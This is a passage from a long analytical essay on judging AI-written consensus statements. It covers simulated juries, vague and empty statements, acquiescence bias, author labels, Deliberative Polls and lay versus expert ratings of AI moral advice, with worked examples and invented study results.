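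A follow-up with 20 more people isolated the effect of choosing among the model's candidates. They preferred the Supernote to a randomly picked candidate 61.5% of the time (interval 57% to 66%). The simulated jury was therefore useful, though the filters may account for some of the preference. When both texts drew on the same original notes, the figure was 59.1%, and the lower end of the interval was 50%.

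The jury's scores were less reliable for predicting how well the notes would do. The researchers included a post only if its Supernote had a simulated score above 0.4, the level at which Community Notes displays a note. When they calculated scores from the human ratings, the Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the best existing notes averaged 0.24. The simulated scores correctly predicted which kind of note would do better, but they overestimated the Supernotes' scores and their chance of reaching the threshold.

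Selection inflation probably explains part of the shortfall, since each Supernote was the best of up to 100 candidates and had to pass the threshold to enter the study. The change of population and the small number of human ratings, about five per note, may also have contributed.

None of these ratings shows that the notes were true. De and colleagues suggest that a future version check whether the linked sources support a note's claims.

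### Screening candidates or certifying a result

The evidence supports using simulated respondents to narrow a long list of candidates to a few. This only requires the model to rank statements better than chance. Both Fish and colleagues' predictions and the Supernotes jury did so when researchers compared them with real ratings. A mistake at this stage can eliminate a good candidate, but people still judge the texts that remain.

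Certifying a result means claiming that a certain share of the public endorses it, so the estimate of that share has to be right. Simulations make their clearest errors in this estimate. The Supernotes fell below the threshold they had all passed in simulation, personas supported nearly every Canadian policy, and simulated groups agreed far more often than the people they represented. Organisers who report simulated support as public endorsement are reporting an unchecked prediction.

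Screening can also be unfair without anyone noticing. If a model predicts conservatives' views poorly, it may discard statements they would have accepted, and a later survey won't reveal this because it covers only the finalists. Organisers can check for the problem by adding a few randomly chosen candidates to the human test and seeing whether any group, such as conservatives, prefers them to the model's finalists.

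## What besides quality wins approval, and how to control for it

A survey of real people can show how many approve of a statement, but not why. Some may approve because it is faithful, sound and specific. Others may approve because it is abstract, would fit anyone or reads well, because of who wrote it, or because they tend to agree with survey questions. Researchers can measure or remove each of these influences, usually at little cost.

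### Agreement on principles, division over cases

The political scientists James Prothro and Charles Grigg surveyed registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida, for their article *Fundamental Principles of Democracy* (1960). About 95% to 98% agreed with each of several general principles, such as that the minority should be free to criticise majority decisions. But the voters divided over ten applications of them. Fewer than half would have let a Communist give a speech in favour of communism in their city, and about half thought that only well-informed people should vote in a city referendum.

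An abstract sentence leaves readers to think of their own examples. Someone who agrees that minorities should be free to criticise probably has in mind a minority she can tolerate. She may still value free speech, but value something else more when the two conflict.

The wording of the questions may partly explain why people gave more democratic answers about the principles than about their applications. Agreeing was the democratic answer for all the principles but the undemocratic answer for most of the applications, so people who agree with everything would have produced the same pattern. But a tendency to agree cannot explain the answers about the Communist's speech, where agreeing was also the democratic answer.

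People who write for approval soon learn that vagueness helps. *Agora* reports an experiment in which 44 American students drafted policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should prefer domestic applicants. GPT-4.1 predicted how much each of 90 previously interviewed people would support each draft, and the students could revise as often as they liked. Those whose policies won the most support earned a $50 bonus. Some students could listen to the interviewees' reasons, while the rest saw only how support was distributed. Both groups raised predicted support from around 50% to between 70% and 75%. One student who had not heard any reasons described adding words "that kind of mask the meaning of the statement itself", and another, who had heard them, concluded that "the less you say, it seems better".

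*Agora* infers that quality and popularity are not equivalent, because the students without access to reasons matched the others' support with statements of lower quality (0.35 against 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1). The evidence is weak. The difference in quality was of borderline significance (p = 0.053) and came mostly from how often the statements acknowledged other views. Specificity was nearly the same in both groups, at 1.57 and 1.68 out of 3. The support was also only predicted by GPT-4.1. Its predictions had matched the interviewees' own positions on the two original policies 82% of the time, but the paper reports no such check for the students' drafts, so the students may have learned to raise the predicted support without raising the interviewees' actual support.

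The remedy is to ask about concrete implications. Organisers could ask people who endorse "fair regulation" of Uber, as both sides did in Taiwan, whether it would require Uber drivers to hold a taxi licence. An even split would show that they had agreed only on the phrase. The choice of cases affects the result. Prothro and Grigg chose hard cases, and easier ones would have made the consensus look deeper. Organisers should therefore include both routine cases and cases that are uncomfortable for each side.

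### Texts that fit anyone

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) describes a demonstration that the psychologist Bertram Forer ran in his own class. He gave 39 students a personality test, and a week later he handed them all the same character sketch, supposedly based on their individual results but taken largely from an astrology book. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students' average rating of how well the sketch described them was about 4.3.

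In one sentence, the students read that they were sometimes extroverted and sometimes introverted, which is true of nearly everyone. A group statement can be similarly broad if it includes a line such as "some people put freedom first, while others put security first". The students also believed that Forer had written the sketch for them personally, so they looked for ways it fitted them. Participants in a deliberation have similar reason to expect a statement to fit them, but fresh respondents don't, unless the organisers introduce it as the view of "people like you".

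If a statement works like Forer's sketch, people should like it equally whether or not it draws on their own opinions. Bakker and colleagues' experiment tests this, because the system secretly ignored one member's opinion. The members it ignored agreed less with the statements, so those statements did not simply fit everybody.

Anyone can add a deliberately empty statement to a survey and see how well it scores, whereas few researchers can hide a member's opinion from the system. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* contains a useful template for such a statement. Five people answered the question "Are we living in a golden age of democracy?" Two said no, two said yes, and one thought Western countries were doing comparatively well. An open-source version of the Habermas Machine, running on a small Llama model, wrote that the concept was "complex and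 contentious", that democracy had made progress but still faced challenges, and that it needed "ongoing reform and improvement".

Almost anyone could agree with that statement, because it does not answer the question. Its riskiest phrase, "the suppression of marginalized voices", might have annoyed the participant who had complained that loud minority groups impose their views on everyone else.

The paper's own word-by-word method produced a statement that took a side: "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". It also included the claims that democracy faces challenges from within and from outside, and that everyone must uphold its principles. But two of the five people had given the opposite answer. The empty statement is arguably more faithful to a group that had no common answer, so a more specific statement can be less faithful.

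The researchers' score nevertheless favoured the word-by-word search, which wrote the committed statement. For each participant, they gave a language model her opinion and measured how well it then predicted the words of the statement. They used the result for the participant whose opinion led to the worst prediction, and lower scores were better. On this question the search averaged 3.2 over three runs, and the Habermas Machine version averaged 10.6. A short sentence that repeats the words of the question is easy to predict, so style may account for much of the difference.

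No participants rated these statements. When the researchers compared a similar score with 42 people's real ratings of statements on abortion, they found a positive correlation, which they called "still somewhat low".

An empty statement for a survey should match the refined one in topic, length and tone, but rule nothing out. Its writer can check that it rules nothing out by asking a few people on each side to name a policy it would forbid. The refined statement has done well if it commits the group to something and wins about as much agreement as the empty one.

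### The habit of agreeing

Some people agree with whatever a survey puts to them, perhaps out of politeness or to save effort. Psychologists call this acquiescence. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser report that about 60% of Americans agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, but in a separate random sample about 57% agreed that social conditions are more to blame.

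A simple model gives an idea of how many people were agreeing out of habit. Suppose a share h of people agree with anything, and that among everyone else a share t support the statement and the rest support its reverse. Agreement with the statement (A) and with its reverse (R) will then be

A = h + (1 − h)t and R = h + (1 − h)(1 − t).

Adding the two gives h = A + R − 1, which is 17% in this example. Support among everyone else is (0.60 − 0.17)/0.83, or about 52%, compared with the 60% a pollster would have reported after asking only the first question.

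Showing a reversed version to half the sample therefore allows a correction, but not every statement has a clear reverse. A proposal for a two-year trial of a 110 km/h limit near cities has at least two, since some opponents want no cut and others want a bigger one. Forced choice, in which respondents pick between the statement and a named alternative, avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the alternative, as the earlier motorway example showed.

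Reversing a statement is also a quick way to check whether it is empty. Hardly anyone thinks transport policy should be unfair, so near-universal agreement that it "should be fair" is not evidence of a good statement. "The limit should fall to 110 km/h near cities" passes the check, because many drivers think the limit should not fall.

Acquiescence matters less when researchers compare statements than when they report a single percentage. If respondents rate a refined statement and an empty one on the same scale, acquiescence raises both scores, so most of its effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

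### Fluent and persuasive prose

Good prose can raise approval because people assume that easy-to-read text was carefully thought out. It can also change their views on the issue, so that they agree with the text by the time they rate it. Researchers need different controls for these two effects.

Style is the easier factor to control for. Length affected members' ratings in the Habermas Machine experiments, and one student in *Agora* described tinkering with single words to raise predicted support. An editor or a language model can rewrite all the texts in a survey to the same length and plain style. Someone who doesn't know the study's purpose should then list what the original and rewritten versions of each text commit people to, because a rewrite can easily soften a demand or drop an exception. It also helps to test the original texts on part of the sample. If a refined statement leads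 a participant's own text by 12 points in the original versions and by 4 in the rewritten ones, about 8 points of the lead came from style.

Persuasion is harder to interpret. After reading an AI model's answer about the minimum wage, one participant in Stray and colleagues' study commented, "I didn't think of it that way before." Comments like this suggest that some people approved of an answer because it gave them a new argument. Stray and colleagues recorded participants' positions on each issue only once, before they read the answer, so we cannot tell from their data how often this happened.

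Respondents should therefore state their position before and after reading. A control group that reads something unrelated should do the same, because some answers change even without the text. If support for a measure rises from 50% to 62% among readers and from 50% to 52% in the control group, the text has persuaded about 10% of its readers, net of any who moved the other way.

Subtracting those 10 points from the endorsement figure would wrongly treat them as an error. Stray and colleagues argue that better arguments ought to persuade, and that a text designed to change nobody's mind would have to leave out the most persuasive facts. But people persuaded by a false claim raise the score just as much. Experts can check the text's factual claims, and researchers can show respondents the best counterargument and ask them again. If support then falls sharply, it depended on respondents hearing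 only one side.

### Naming an AI as the author

Approval can also depend on who people think wrote a text. The labelled ratings discussed earlier involved mini-publics, which readers may defer to. A label naming an AI system seems more likely to lower approval.

*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) tested this on 1,850 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read short descriptions of six tasks in a public deliberation, such as summarising contributions or combining opinions. The descriptions named an AI as the facilitator for three randomly chosen tasks and a human for the other three. After each description, respondents rated how interested they would be in taking part and judged the quality of the process on five items, including trust and fairness.

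Naming an AI lowered interest by 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) and quality ratings by 0.29 points (about 0.22). These effects are small, but the effect on quality ratings was larger for people more worried about AI. The results imply a drop of about 0.48 points for someone one standard deviation more worried than average, and about 0.10 points for someone one standard deviation less worried. People objected especially to AI doing the tasks that consensus tools perform, such as summarising content and combining opinions, and less to AI fact-checkers.

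The respondents judged descriptions of a process and never saw anything an AI had written. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that experience might make people more favourable, which could explain why members of the Habermas Machine groups preferred statements they knew an algorithm had written. The size of the effect on a finished statement is therefore uncertain. But if one group worries more about AI than others, an AI label could lower that group's support and make a statement look divisive when its content isn't.

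Blinding removes the effect as long as respondents can't guess the author. Many people now think they can recognise AI-written text, so researchers should ask respondents at the end of the survey who they thought wrote each text. If those who guessed "AI" gave lower ratings, the blinding may have failed, or they may have attributed the text to a machine because they disliked it. Rewriting every text in one style makes guessing harder.

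### Cross-party approval without any deliberation

Stray and colleagues' study shows how easily a text can win approval from opposing sides, even though such approval looks like stronger evidence of quality than a high overall percentage, because the two sides presumably look for different faults.

One study proposed a testable definition of political neutrality for AI models, under which a neutral answer to a political question is one that both sides approve of equally and as much as possible. The study took 20 issues on which Americans disagree, such as abortion, gun control and student debt, and divided people on each issue by their answer to a standard survey question. For each issue, it used ten questions adapted from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly slanted towards either side.

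Five AI models answered all 200 questions with minimal instructions. GPT 5.4 wrote three more answers to each question, bringing the total to 1,600. Two of the three each argued for one side, and the other gave each side a short paragraph, followed by a sentence on trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. The 7,434 participants each read one answer on each of four issues and responded to seven statements about it, which produced 208,152 ratings. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral.

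| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Every issue had at least one kind of answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers on school vouchers and on legal protection for hate speech reached 0.70 with both, but high scores were harder to reach on abortion and healthcare. Answers to slanted questions scored lower than answers to neutral ones.

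The two sides' average approval of the balanced answers differed by only 0.01. Equal space for both sides did not guarantee this, since one side might have trusted AI less or found its own arguments badly put. Participants also rarely disliked the balanced answers. When Stray and colleagues averaged the seven ratings a participant gave an answer, the result was 0.25 or lower for 4% of the balanced answers and 14% of the one-sided ones. Some participants rejected balance itself, including one who wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

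None of these texts came out of a deliberation in which people submitted opinions, criticised drafts or voted on them. GPT 5.4 wrote the balanced answers from the same short instructions, which worked on issue after issue. The scores above 0.60 are averages over ten answers to ten different questions, so they don't depend on one lucky text. Even the default answers, written without a request for balance, averaged at least 0.59 with both sides.

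Cross-party approval of a statement is evidence that the process behind it worked only to the extent that it exceeds the approval the same respondents give to a text produced without that process. Suppose an assembly publishes a summary of its members' views that scores 0.70 with both Democrats and Republicans. If a text that a model wrote from one prompt scored 0.68 with both groups, the organisers could credit deliberation with a gain of at most 0.02, so the 0.70 alone would not prove that deliberation had bridged the divide.

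This comparison would be unfair to an assembly that recommended a policy, because the balanced answers only describe a disagreement. A proposal should instead be compared with a compromise that a model drafts from the question alone. We shouldn't expect that draft to reach 0.68, and an assembly whose proposal scored 0.60 with both sides might have achieved a great deal.

Participants in the study who gave low ratings often complained of generic or boilerplate talking points, which is some evidence that blandness alone does not win approval. But Stray and colleagues did not include an empty answer, so it is unknown how one would have scored. They acknowledge that approval is not the same as truth. They expect the need to satisfy both sides to push models towards accuracy, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other, but they leave testing this to future research.

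### Integrated views or acceptable wording

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, makes a related objection to the Habermas Machine, whose makers judge it mainly by how highly participants rank its statements. He argues that participants may rank a statement highly because they have taken in one another's reasons and moved towards a shared view, or because the model has found wording that everyone could accept without reconsidering anything. Rankings look the same in both cases, so he argues that the Habermas Machine's results cannot settle which explanation is right, though he does not claim that they are wrong.

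He would measure instead what theorists of deliberation call meta-consensus. People have reached it when they agree on how the various considerations bear on the decision, even if they still disagree about what to do. The Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies, estimates this from a survey before and after the deliberation. Participants rate 20 to 40 considerations, such as "motorway noise damages people's health", and rank a few policies. For each pair of participants i and j, researchers calculate how strongly their ratings of the considerations correlate, c_ij, and how strongly their rankings of the policies correlate, p_ij. The index is

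DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |c_ij − p_ij| over all pairs).

The index equals 1 if every two people disagree about the policies exactly as much as they disagree about the considerations. If the average difference between these two levels of disagreement falls from 0.40 to 0.35, the index rises from 0.20 to 0.30. A rise of 0.10 is about the average gain in the twelve citizens' assemblies that Flechtner uses for comparison.

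His logical point is sound, and other results from the Habermas Machine and its predecessor only partly answer it. Bakker and colleagues' experiment showed that the earlier system did more than find phrases that please everyone. Opinions in Habermas Machine groups also converged after members read group statements, but did not converge among people who read only one another's opinions. The statements may have helped members understand other people's reasons, or a well-written text may have persuaded them. The index might have helped distinguish these possibilities, but the researchers did not measure it.

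Flechtner's own experiments are less relevant to this question because they used AI agents, whereas the opinions, critiques and final votes in the Habermas Machine all came from people. The experiments consist of 1,980 runs, 1,320 of them with a discussion, each using a group of five agents. The agents talked about as respectfully and reasonably as people do but gained only about 0.03 on the index, even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate. They also started with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies. These results are a good reason not to let AI agents deliberate in place of citizens. Flechtner adds that language models are poor at producing coherent rankings, but the Habermas Machine's predictor learned from real participants' rankings.

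Researchers could test his objection by measuring the index in Habermas Machine groups before and after a session. A group of five has only ten pairs, so they would have to combine the results of many groups. They should also measure it among strangers who only read the final statement. If the strangers gained as much as the members, the text would be conveying the shared reasoning by itself, and taking part would have added little.

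The best reply to Flechtner is that acceptable wording can be useful common ground. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such agreements "incompletely theorized", meaning that people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Three residents may all support a lower speed limit near cities, one because of the noise, another to save fuel, and a third because she fears a nationwide cut. Flechtner says that his framework belongs to the deliberative tradition, and that theorists who mainly want to add up preferences accurately might judge these tools differently.

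This reply works only if the text is specific enough to settle something. The three residents have agreed on a policy if the text specifies a speed limit and where it applies, but not if it calls for "a responsible approach to speed". *Agora* warns that people may support a policy for incompatible reasons. That matters much less than incompatible readings, because people who read a text differently will quarrel as soon as somebody applies it. Vague wording can still be useful, for instance to keep peace talks going, but the parties have then agreed only to keep talking and should not present the text as a settlement. Researchers who want to know whether acceptable wording reflects common ground should ask the people who endorse it what it implies.

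### A study that can tell quality from palatability

Suppose that a citizens' assembly has used a consensus tool to write a statement on motorway speed limits. The organisers recruit 1,800 fresh respondents and randomly show each of them one of three texts:

- The refined statement: "For two years, the limit should be 110 km/h within 20 km of large cities and 130 km/h elsewhere. Parliament should then vote on whether to keep it, using published figures on emissions and noise."
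- An empty statement: "Motorway limits affect drivers, residents and the environment in different ways. Any decision should take all these interests into account, treat people fairly and rest on the best available evidence."
- A participant's statement: "The limit should be 110 km/h on every motorway from next year. This would save fuel and reduce noise, and most journeys would take only a few minutes longer."

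The participant's statement is the opinion, among those members wrote at the start, that other members rated highest. Comparing against it shows whether the later steps added anything. This is worth checking because, in the examples in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, the original Habermas Machine's statement on two of three issues is one participant's paragraph with only slight changes.

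An editor gives the three texts the same style and roughly the same length, and nobody tells the respondents who wrote them. Respondents state their own position, read the text and say whether they agree with it. They then consider three cases:

1. Next year, may people drive at 130 km/h on a motorway 80 km from the nearest city?
2. Next year, may they do so 10 km from Lyon?
3. May the government keep a lower limit near Lyon for a third year without a vote in parliament?

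For each case, readers answer "yes", "no" or "the statement doesn't settle this". Finally, they learn how the text's writers would answer, say again whether they agree with the text, and restate their own position on the issue.

Two coders who do not know where the texts came from rate specificity on *Agora*'s scale, which gives 0 for no clear stance, 1 for a general direction, 2 for one definite detail and 3 for several details that depend on one another. The organisers also calculate a shared reading score. For each of the three cases, they find whether "yes" or "no" was the more common answer among people who agreed with the text, and calculate the share of those people who gave it. The score is the average of the three shares. Random answers would give about a third.

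The table shows invented results, including those for a different refined statement the tool might have written: "Limits should be lower where this would do the most good. The government should introduce changes gradually, after consulting drivers and residents, and should review them regularly."

| | Refined: a good result | Refined: merely palatable | Empty | Participant's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
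| Agree with the text | 66% | 74% | 71% | 48% |
| Specificity (0–3) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Shared reading among those who agree | 84% | 41% | 34% | 80% |
| Agree and share the reading | 55% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| Still agree after learning the authors' answers | 62% | 49% | (no answers to give) | 46% |

The palatable statement does best in the first row, but that is not enough reason for an organiser to prefer it. Its 3-point lead over the empty text is within the margin of error of about ±5 points for two groups of 600. People who agree with it also read it in different ways, and it loses a third of its support once they learn what its writers meant.

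The good statement has 5 points less agreement than the empty one, which is a small loss for a text that settles all three cases. It has 18 points more agreement than the participant's statement, so the process produced a position that more people could agree with, and the text did not become vague. The fourth row multiplies the first by the third to give the share of all respondents who agree with a statement and read it in the same way. On an average case, this share is 55% for the good statement and 30% for the palatable one.

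The habit of agreeing should affect approval of all three texts about equally, so it has little influence on the differences between them. Persuasion may affect the texts unequally. If the refined statement changes more people's positions than the other texts do, the organisers should report how many people changed position and have experts check the claims that may have changed their minds.

A statement can pass this test and still be unsound or unfaithful. Respondents cannot know whether a lower limit near cities would reduce emissions much, or whether the assembly's members wanted a trial rather than a permanent change. Experts have to judge the first question and the members the second. A test with one text of each kind is also weak evidence about the tool that wrote the refined one, so anyone evaluating the tool should repeat the study on several issues. The organisers should choose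 the cases before the tool produces its statement, because someone who has seen the statement can easily pick cases that it settles.

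## Whether people who have not deliberated are the right judges

A fresh respondent may spend five minutes on a statement that an assembly's members debated for months. If she rejects it, perhaps she has simply not heard what they heard. The case for asking her anyway has three premises:

1. Organisers present the refined statement as the position of a whole public.
2. It can be the public's position only if members of the public would accept it.
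3. Fresh respondents' answers show what members of the public would accept.

On this argument, no one can call a statement the public's position until people who took no part in writing it have endorsed it. Their endorsement is not sufficient, because they could also endorse an empty or mistaken statement.

The first premise is false for texts that speak only for the people who produced them, such as the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders' letter. Where organisers do claim to speak for the public, they may mean that citizens must recognise themselves in the result, or that people should first weigh their aims against conflicting values. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) calls these the mirror criterion and the reflective criterion. An ordinary opinion poll may meet the mirror criterion but not the reflective one.

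The same ambiguity affects the words "would accept". The second premise is most plausible if they mean "would accept after some thought", because nobody expects a complicated pension reform to win instant approval. The third is most plausible if they mean "accept now". If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion does not follow. A defender of the test must show either that people's present views are the ones that count or that their quick answers are a good guide to their considered ones.

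### Fishkin's considered judgment

The political scientist James Fishkin rejects the first of these options. He developed the Deliberative Poll, in which a representative sample answers a survey, studies balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. Participants do not have to agree on a joint statement. Fishkin treats their final answers as the public's considered judgment, meaning what people would think if they had a good opportunity to consider the issue.

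On this view, a gap between participants and fresh respondents may be a sign of success. Deliberative Polls would have little purpose if they always gave the same results as ordinary polls. Fishkin compares the choice between the two to a choice between a jury's votes before and after a trial, where nobody would convict someone based on the first vote.

Revel and Pénigaud point out that the claim is counterfactual, because it concerns a hypothetical public that has deliberated. Counterfactual claims can still be useful, as when doctors ask what an unconscious patient would have chosen. But this claim needs evidence that deliberation itself changed people's answers, and that it would have changed another sample's answers in the same way.

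### How far deliberation moves people

The first kind of evidence requires a control group. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a Deliberative Poll that had one. In October 2023, Meta and the Stanford lab that Fishkin leads brought 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States together online for a weekend to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. A control group of another 1,108 people only answered the surveys before and after the weekend. Both groups rated 36 proposals, nearly all on a scale from 0 (opposed) to 10 (in favour).

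The effect of taking part is the deliberators' change minus the control group's change,

E = (P_2 − P_1) − (C_2 − C_1),

where P and C are the average ratings of deliberators and controls, before (1) and after (2) the weekend. The table includes the largest effect in each country.

| Proposal for chatbots | Country | Deliberators, before → after | Controls, before → after | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
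| Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | Brazil | 5.08 → 4.02 | 5.75 → 5.85 | −1.15 |
| The same | United States | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.60 |
| The same | Germany | 4.14 → 3.23 | 4.43 → 3.98 | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | Spain | 7.32 → 8.15 | 7.33 → 7.17 | +0.99 |
| Take information mainly from the user's national organisations | Germany | 5.32 → 5.80 | 6.02 → 5.49 | +1.01 |

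In Brazil, deliberators turned against letting chatbots use past conversations without informing the user, while the control group stayed mildly in favour. A refined statement that banned the practice might please the deliberators and fail with fresh respondents. Fishkin could call that learning, but learning would not explain the whole gap. The final gap consists of the gap at the start plus the effect of taking part:

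P_2 − C_2 = (P_1 − C_1) + E.

The final gap in Brazil was 1.83 points, of which 0.67 existed before anyone deliberated.

The German results show why a control group matters. Deliberators' support for using past conversations without informing the user fell by 0.91 points, but support also fell by 0.45 points in the control group, which did not deliberate. On national organisations, more than half of the effect comes from a fall in the control group that the report does not explain.

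Across all 36 proposals and four countries, 30 of the 144 effects were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance. But deliberation seldom changed the overall verdict. After the weekend, the two groups' averages fell on opposite sides of the midpoint in only six of the 144 comparisons, and in three of those six they were no more than half a point apart. For most of these proposals, the views of people who had not deliberated were therefore a good guide to the views of those who had. This gives some support to the third premise, though many participants already knew the subject at first hand, since about 60% had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. The gap between the two groups might be much larger for an unfamiliar subject such as the single transferable vote.

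Chang and colleagues say that their weighted results generalise to each country's population, but this is doubtful because only a third of the 16,344 people first interviewed were interested in taking part, and only 38.9% of those invited took part. The weights adjust for characteristics such as age, gender and education, but not for willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. The control group also came from the people who had expressed interest, so it did not quite represent the general public either. Those who took part may also have been more willing to change their minds than those who did not.

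The results also do not show what changed people's minds. It could have been the briefing, the experts or the discussion. It could also have been using chatbots, since the share of deliberators who had used one rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. The changes are not necessarily improvements, because a slanted briefing or a persuasive neighbour can also change opinions.

If deliberation reveals what the public would think, separate groups from the same public should end up with similar views. The forum could not test this because it had only one sample per country. Deliberation sometimes moved countries in opposite directions. For example, it lowered support in Brazil (E = −0.55) and raised it in Spain (+0.49) for the proposal that chatbots should present international organisations' perspectives even where these conflict with local or national ones. Informed Brazilians and Spaniards may disagree,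 but holding two forums in each country would show how much of such a difference is due to the particular participants and discussions.

### Right but unpopular

One objection to the second premise comes from the epistemic view of mini-publics. On this view, mini-publics are valuable because informed people tend to reach better decisions, but a better decision may be unpopular. *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont, 2017) discusses an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A country's lenient sentencing works well until an offender who received community service commits a horrific crime. Politicians can then win votes by demanding harsher sentences, even if these would be too expensive or increase crime. Pettit would therefore give oversight of sentencing to a commission that represents both experts and the public.

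Suppose the commission recommends keeping the lenient sentences and 70% of fresh respondents reject its advice. If harsher sentences would increase crime, the survey gives no reason to think the commission is wrong.

Lafont's concern is whether a mini-public should have the power to decide, and she does not claim that the 70% are right. In her view, democracy requires that citizens can endorse the laws they live under as their own, for reasons they can accept. If they must follow a body whose reasons they do not share, they are deferring to it blindly. She also objects to the epistemic view. If good decisions are all that matters, a panel of specialists might do better than randomly chosen citizens, and it is hard to see why uninformed people should vote in elections.

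Supporters of mini-publics can answer that the members are ordinary citizens, so the rest of us would have reached the same conclusion in their place. Lafont replies that no individual can assume this, because members in the minority heard the same evidence and still disagreed, and an outsider may share the minority's values.

In a hypothetical assembly of 100 people, 40 favour a lower speed limit at the start and 60 oppose it. By the end, the original 40 still favour it and 30 opponents have joined them, making 70 in favour. An outsider who knows only the final vote might think there was a 70% chance that she would have ended up in favour. If she opposes the lower limit now, 50% is a better estimate, because only half of the opponents changed their minds. Organisers could help outsiders by publishing this breakdown, but it would not give them a reason to want a lower limit.

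Fishkin's best reply is that the public need not defer blindly to a Deliberative Poll, because a well-run one can identify the reasons that changed participants' minds, and organisers can publish them. A government also has to decide either way, and if it wants to follow a majority, the one that has examined the issue seems the better choice. Lafont answers that citizens who examine the published reasons are trusting their own judgment rather than the mini-public's, and that many will find that its majority opposes their values. She also thinks that keeping decisions away from an uninformed public leaves that public open to manipulation. In her view, politicians could not easily bring back the death penalty in Europe, because most Europeans have a settled conviction against it.

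Lafont does not treat the public's rejection of a statement as final either. She accepts that a good mini-public shows what most people would think if they were informed, and she wants minorities to use such results to challenge the majority. She sees a large gap between the mini-public's views and the public's as a reason for the public to look at the evidence again.

The epistemic view is still reasonable when a decision cannot wait until the public is persuaded, as in an epidemic. A government can follow an unpopular recommendation because the evidence for it is strong, and answer to voters later. But it should defend the decision as its own and not claim that the public has endorsed it. The second premise still limits what organisers may say in the public's name, but it does not limit which statements can be true.

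### Refined moral judgments

It is harder to say what would make a moral judgment right, because no later event settles it in the way that crime figures can settle a forecast. Suppose a panel of ethicists concludes, after long reflection, that doctors should never hide a diagnosis from a patient, and most of the public disagrees. How much this counts against the panel depends on whether people reject wrong judgments more often than right ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the judgment is right, given that the public rejects it, is

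pr / (pr + (1 − p)w),

where p is the probability that it was right before anyone asked the public, r is the share of right judgments that the public rejects and w is the share of wrong ones.

Suppose a group's moral judgment has an 80% chance of being right before the public considers it. If the public rejects 60% of right judgments and 70% of wrong ones, rejection lowers that probability only to 77%, and approval raises it only to 84%. If the public rejects 20% of right judgments and 80% of wrong ones, rejection lowers it to 50% and approval raises it to 94%. To measure these rejection rates, researchers would need a list of moral judgments already known to be right or wrong, and any such list would be open to dispute.

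Studies of how lay people rate moral advice offer indirect evidence, because they show what wins approval. In *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) showed 404 people one question each from an advice column, with the columnist's reply and one from ChatGPT. Readers found ChatGPT's replies more balanced, complete and empathetic than the columnists'. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing the source, and GPT-4's scored higher than university students'. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes that advantage to style.

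*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) made a more demanding comparison, between GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas and that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the 900 raters found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

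Lay readers might miss flaws that specialists would notice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tested this with 20 of Appiah's dilemmas. In autumn 2023 they recruited 100 lay readers from a survey website, 69 business students and 18 ethics experts, mostly academics and clergy. They gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, so that style would matter less. Some participants rated single pieces of advice, while others compared Appiah's advice with GPT-4's and chose the more useful one without knowing who wrote which. Lay readers chose GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time, business students 51.3% and experts 55.5%.

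The experts therefore did not contradict the lay readers, but only 11 of them made these choices, and the 95% interval for their preference runs from about 34% to 75%. Judging advice useful is also different from judging it right. A reader can find advice useful because it sets out the considerations well, and still decide the other way.

In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues asked one group, before it saw any advice, whether it would rather hear from a human expert or an AI. They chose the expert 72.6% of the time. Among people who read both pieces of advice, those told who wrote each one preferred that of the expert, Appiah, 53.2% of the time, and those not told preferred it 46.3% of the time. Many people who would turn down a source in advance evidently like what it writes, so a survey that asks whether people trust ethicists or AI systems on moral questions is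 weak evidence of whether they would reject a particular judgment.

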